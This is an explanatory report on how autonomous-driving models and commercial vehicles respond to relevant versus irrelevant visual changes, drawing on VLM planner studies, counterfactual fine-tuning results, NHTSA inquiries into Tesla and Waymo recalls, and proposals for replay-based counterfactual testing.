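The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which would be 1 if every path matched its decision. Senna, the previous version, scored 0.637, and Senna-2 scored 0.760. The table shows what each stage contributed, with at-fault collisions given as a share of 256 closed-loop test scenes.

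| Training | Agreement (F1) | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.701 | 14.4% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 0.764 | 11.8% |
| All three | 0.760 | 7.7% |

The second stage raised agreement, and collisions fell slightly afterward. The third stage reduced collisions more but didn't raise agreement, so better agreement can't explain most of the improvement in safety.

The planner responds to the VLM's decisions. When Song, Chen and colleagues fixed the decision at "accelerate", "keep speed" or "decelerate" for a whole drive on an empty road, the car's speed followed that decision. This is better evidence than the F1 score because it comes from an intervention.

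However, neither result shows whether the decision changes for the right reasons from one scene to another. If the VLM chooses to slow down on a clear street only because it is dusk, and the planner follows, the two networks agree. They also agree if a pedestrian steps into the road, the VLM chooses "keep speed" and the planner keeps its speed. The second-stage loss is then zero, so it does not correct the error. A system that always chose "keep speed, go straight" and always planned that path would also have zero loss, as a constant output does under a consistency penalty. The first stage makes such a collapse unlikely, but the agreement term does not prevent it.

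### Counterfactual reasoning and the mix of actions

Some researchers train VLMs to write about what would have happened if something in the scene had been different, hoping the models will learn what causes accidents. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether this works by fine-tuning two versions of each of five small VLMs on about 6,700 dashcam videos, some of which show accidents. Both versions had to describe the scene and choose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep". One version also wrote a what-if question and its answer before deciding.

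The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for each type of video, without and with the what-if step. The last column is calculated from the make-up of the test set, in which half the videos call for "keep" and a quarter call for each of the other two decisions.

| Model | Stop | Decelerate | Keep | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 51.4 → 46.4 |
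| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 51.6 → 52.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 48.5 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 44.6 → 43.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 45.8 → 41.9 |

Every model got better at stopping when it should but worse at carrying on when that was correct. A model can produce this pattern by answering "stop" more often, without getting better at telling the two kinds of video apart. In a separate test on normal driving videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases with the what-if step and 25% without it. Further training with rewards left most of this difference in place.

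To test whether the models identified causes, Oh and Lee masked parts of the videos from before the collision. They hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background, and counted how often the decision changed. Hiding the object that caused the accident is usually a relevant change, while hiding either of the others is irrelevant. The table shows the results for two of the models.

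| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without what-if | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with what-if | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, without what-if | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, with what-if | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was hidden than in the other two cases. The models changed theirs about equally often whatever was hidden, and the what-if step raised all the rates together. This is the main reason Oh and Lee conclude that the models hadn't learned to pick out causes. They also estimated which image regions influenced the models' words. The what-if step hardly changed how much these regions overlapped with the object that caused the accident. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decisions, the overlap was 17.4% without the step and 17.5% with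 it.

The masking result is convincing for these models, but rates near 50% suggest a lot of random variation. A model that ignored the video and picked "stop", "decelerate" and "keep" at random with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% would give different answers on two runs 56% of the time. A more even mix of answers would raise that figure, which may be why the what-if versions changed their decisions more often.

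The models were also weak at the task. The best one was right about as often as a model that always answered "keep", which would be right in 50% of the test videos. The labels came from a larger VLM, and when people checked 100 of them, they found 86 usable. A stronger model with better labels might gain more from the same training.

Oh and Lee call the what-if text a linguistic shortcut, but one of their tests complicates that explanation. They added either hazard-related or harmless text to normal driving videos. If words about danger triggered the caution, the hazard text should have had the larger effect. But with the what-if step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly stopped or slowed in 72% of cases after hazard text and 79% after harmless text. The shift towards caution is well supported, but its cause remains unclear.

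In a related shift, training with counterfactual reasoning cut the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.5 m sideways from 6.6% to 1.9% on an existing driving dataset with counterfactual questions. Where the human driver had made such a move, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%, so the model also moved aside less often when it should have. Because nuScenes consists mostly of straight driving, planning fewer sideways moves can lower the average path error and be mistaken for better reasoning.

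### Testing on unseen kinds of edit

A policy trained on edited pairs may learn to recognise the editing instead of the hazard, so the best test would use kinds of edits absent from its training. No driving study appears to have done this yet. Foutter and colleagues trained on unedited images and tested on edited ones, but they didn't train on scene pairs.

A somewhat encouraging result comes from outside driving. In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) trained networks on images from before and after an action, and the networks learned to represent the action separately from the scene around it. The method clearly beat earlier ones on test images that differed from the training data. However, recognising what changed between two pictures is easier than planning the right path for each, and a policy on the road sees only one version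 of the scene.

Image pairs that could be used to test this in driving already exist. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes 400 pairs for each of four edits to NAVSIM images: removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding heavy rain. It warns that the editor can fail silently, for example by leaving part of the vehicle visible or altering other road users, so people would have to check the pairs. Researchers could then train a policy on similar edits that remove vehicles or turn day into night, and test it on the inserted pedestrians and the rain. Training and testing would each include one relevant change and one largely irrelevant change. With 400 independent pairs of each kind, the flip rates would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

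## Small visual changes on real roads

On a real road, light, traffic and the car's own position all change at once. The car may also combine its camera images with a map, data from other sensors and data from a moment earlier. Evidence from real roads comes from experiments that put altered objects or lights in front of real cameras, and from records of cars in everyday use.

### Altered signs and flashing lights

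Many cars read traffic signs with a camera and show them to the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of these commercial systems against physical attacks from earlier academic work. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but this success did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

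One likely reason is memory. The researchers found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory, for example until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an alteration therefore has to prevent detection in every frame where detection is possible. Suppose there are 20 such frames and the alteration works in 90% of single frames. If the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden in only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of approaches. If success depends mainly on something that stays constant during an approach, such as the weather, the share could be as high as 90%.

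False detections are worse when a system stores the signs it detects. If the system has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless mark for a sign in any one frame, it will do so at least once in 64% of approaches with 20 independent frames. A system that stores a sign after a single detection would then store one that doesn't exist. Requiring several detections would prevent most of these errors, but the system would take longer to recognise real signs.

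*PaniCar* (2025) examines the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, a disturbance that occurs without any attacker. Cars with driver assistance switched on had crashed into these vehicles, and the researchers wanted to know whether the lights contributed. They recorded such lights with commercial driver-assistance cameras and ran object detectors on the video. Adding a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, did not solve the detection problem they found. A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, but flashing lights disturb the image repeatedly for as long as the vehicle is in view.

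The experiment shows how the lights affect object detectors, not how a particular car would brake. The change is still relevant because the lights should make a driver more careful. If they instead make the vehicle harder for the software to detect, they push the driving decision toward less caution.

### Radar, lidar and maps

A mistake in one camera frame affects braking only if the rest of the system fails to correct it. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, so shadows and sun glare don't affect it. Lidar uses its own laser light and registers a shadow as flat road, though fog and dust scatter the beam. If the camera misses a traffic light, a map can still indicate that one should be there.

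The benefit depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each report an obstacle in 1% of scenes without one and miss 5% of real obstacles, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if the camera reports an obstacle | 1% | 5% |
| Brake if both sensors report one | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Brake if either sensor reports one | 1.99% | 0.25% |

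Under these simple rules, a second sensor makes the car either steadier when nothing relevant has changed or more responsive when something has, but not both. A real system can do better by giving each sensor more weight in the conditions where it works well. Radar and lidar add little to some decisions, such as whether to stop at a traffic light, because neither can detect the light's color.

Flip rates from single images don't transfer directly to a complete car, because radar may override a camera error that lasts one frame, while a tracker may prolong it. Other sensors can also hide a weakness in the cameras for years, until the manufacturer removes those sensors or they fail too.

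### Unexpected braking by Teslas

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. That November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began receiving more complaints. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported that their cars braked suddenly for no apparent reason while controlling their own speed.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 16 February 2022 into unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 cars. The opening file, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), lists 354 complaints, although the closing file gives 314 for the same date. By 4 May, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports.

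NHTSA's closing file, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes vehicles typically losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², close to an ordinary firm stop. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that could explain the braking, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. If shadows caused the braking, an irrelevant visual change altered the driving decision. But this explanation rests on drivers' reports, and NHTSA did not confirm it.

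NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch to cameras alone. Radar may previously have overruled false camera detections. The timing can't prove that losing radar caused the patterns, because the switch also brought new software. Publicity may also have affected the figures, since complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage.

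By the end, NHTSA had counted 1,182 reports of its own and 25,731 from Tesla. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but these counts aren't enough to separate their effect from that of later software changes or of owners who stopped reporting.

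NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. It had found no collisions, and the cars had stayed in their lanes. Drivers had typically overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

A second Tesla inquiry concerns the opposite fault, in which the car keeps driving when its cameras no longer have a clear enough view. It covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

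On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The count had risen to nine crashes, including the fatal one. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

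In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA alleges that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla estimated that an update to its software for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Because this estimate concerns different software in the same scene, it doesn't show whether the cars would have braked in time without the glare or dust.

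In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. This question connects the two Tesla inquiries, because software that needs stronger evidence before it brakes will brake for fewer shadows but may also miss the faint outline of a car in the glare.

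NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish eight of its answers, including those about radar, false braking and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 6 August 2026).

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's driverless robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Several of the company's recalls concern objects or signals that the cars failed to recognise or obey.

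| Recall filed | Vehicles | Events | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | How the software detected the object or how it responded |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses; 12 citations | A mistaken judgement that the car was blocking a priority vehicle |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Giving priority to other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both |
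| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Failure to identify the closure correctly, in at least 8 cases |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision at a junction controlled by a police officer | Failure to keep obeying a stop signal after traffic hid the officer |

The cause of the barrier collisions is still unclear. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists failures of detection and response as possible causes but doesn't say how many collisions each caused. Extra sensors may help little with a chain across the road, because a chain is so thin that it returns few laser points and fills few camera pixels.

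The school bus recall has no documented visual cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then calculated that they might be in its way or in the way of another priority vehicle, and drove on. The fault appeared after a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Testing whether the software could recognize a school bus in a picture would have missed this fault. Similarly, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down without stopping.

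Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car evidently needed help to identify the signals. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account.

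In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The evidence for a visual cause is stronger at construction sites. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. The cause Waymo gives for these, listed in the table, is less certain. All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by 29 June.

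More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing the recall filing, reports that between 1 October and 6 November eight cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Three more drove into a marked construction area on 9 November, after Waymo had already restricted where its cars could drive. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

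An ordinary road map is little help with temporary closures and may even show a closed lane as open. The Waymo events resemble the failures in CARLA, where policies missed a construction site once its usual markers were gone. But the published accounts don't show which cones, signs or vehicles Waymo's software overlooked, or whether it would have recognised the closure if one more had been present.

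The last recall in the table comes closest to a scene pair. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarises the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. In the collision that Waymo linked to this fault, a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the traffic.

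Losing sight of the officer was an irrelevant change, because the order to stop still applied. Waymo found that the software had stopped applying the signal while the officer was out of view. The sign-recognition systems described earlier avoid this kind of error by keeping a sign in memory until the car has passed it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

### What incident records lack

A documented incident proves that an error got past every sensor and safeguard in the car, which a test on single images can't show. It rarely proves what caused the error, because there is no matching scene without the suspected cause to compare it with. If a Tesla brakes beside the shadow of a bridge, nobody has a recording of the same moment without the shadow. If someone drives the same road an hour later, the sunlight, the traffic and perhaps the car's position in its lane will be different.

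Records of failures also leave out similar scenes that the car handled well. Suppose 60% of drivers who complained about unexpected braking mentioned shadows. If 60% of comparable driving also involves shadows, then shadows make no difference to the risk. If only 20% does, the rate of unexpected braking is six times as high with shadows as without them. NHTSA's closing file gives neither percentage.

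The number of stopped buses that the cars met would be a more useful basis for a citation rate than the total distance driven. When NHTSA opened the school bus inquiry in October 2025, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars drove about 14 million miles in the roughly seven weeks that the 12 citations cover, and received less than one citation per million miles. If they met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, the citation rate was 1.2%, and if they met 20,000, it was 0.06%. Some violations also don't lead to citations, including the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025.

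Some crashes may never be recorded. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter on Tesla's crash data that a severe crash can disable the equipment that would have reported it. The most serious failures could therefore be the most likely to be missing.

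Investigators outside the company usually can't run the car's software either. They can see what the car did and read the company's explanation, but they can't test how the same software would respond to a slightly different scene. Frequent updates make such testing harder because the company may soon replace the version involved in a crash.

### Replaying a drive with one thing altered

A company could create the missing half of the pair from its own recordings. To find out whether a shadow made a car brake, its engineers could take four steps:

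1. They replay the original sensor data several times through the software version that was in the car. If it doesn't brake again, the replay has left out something that mattered.
2. They remove the shadow from every camera and frame in which it appears, and keep everything else.
3. They replay the edited recording equally often.
4. As a control, they make an edit of similar size to the road surface but leave the shadow in place.

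If the software brakes in every original and control replay but never when the shadow is removed, the shadow was necessary for the braking in that scene. Repeating the test on a random sample of ordinary drives, with similar shadows added, would show how often such shadows cause braking.

If a car has several kinds of sensor, the edit has to cover the data from all of them. This is easier for shadows, because radar and lidar hardly detect them. Once the car's behaviour differs from the recording, a simulator has to replace it.

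Neither NHTSA's findings in the two Tesla inquiries nor Waymo's recall reports on barriers, school buses and construction zones include a replay of this kind. NHTSA comes closest in its July letter, where it asks Tesla for crash videos, drawings of the planned path and simulated recreations of the car's display. These could show what the software perceived before each crash, but not what it would have done in a clearer scene. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's newer way of processing camera signals would have improved detection, which changes the software rather than the scene.

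Glare is difficult to remove from a recording because an overexposed area may contain no trace of the car behind it. An editor would have to paint that car in, and the test result would depend on how clearly they drew it. Adding glare is easier. Engineers could start with a clear recording in which the software brakes for a vehicle ahead, add glare in small steps, and record the strength at which the software no longer brakes. They could also check whether it has warned the driver by that point.
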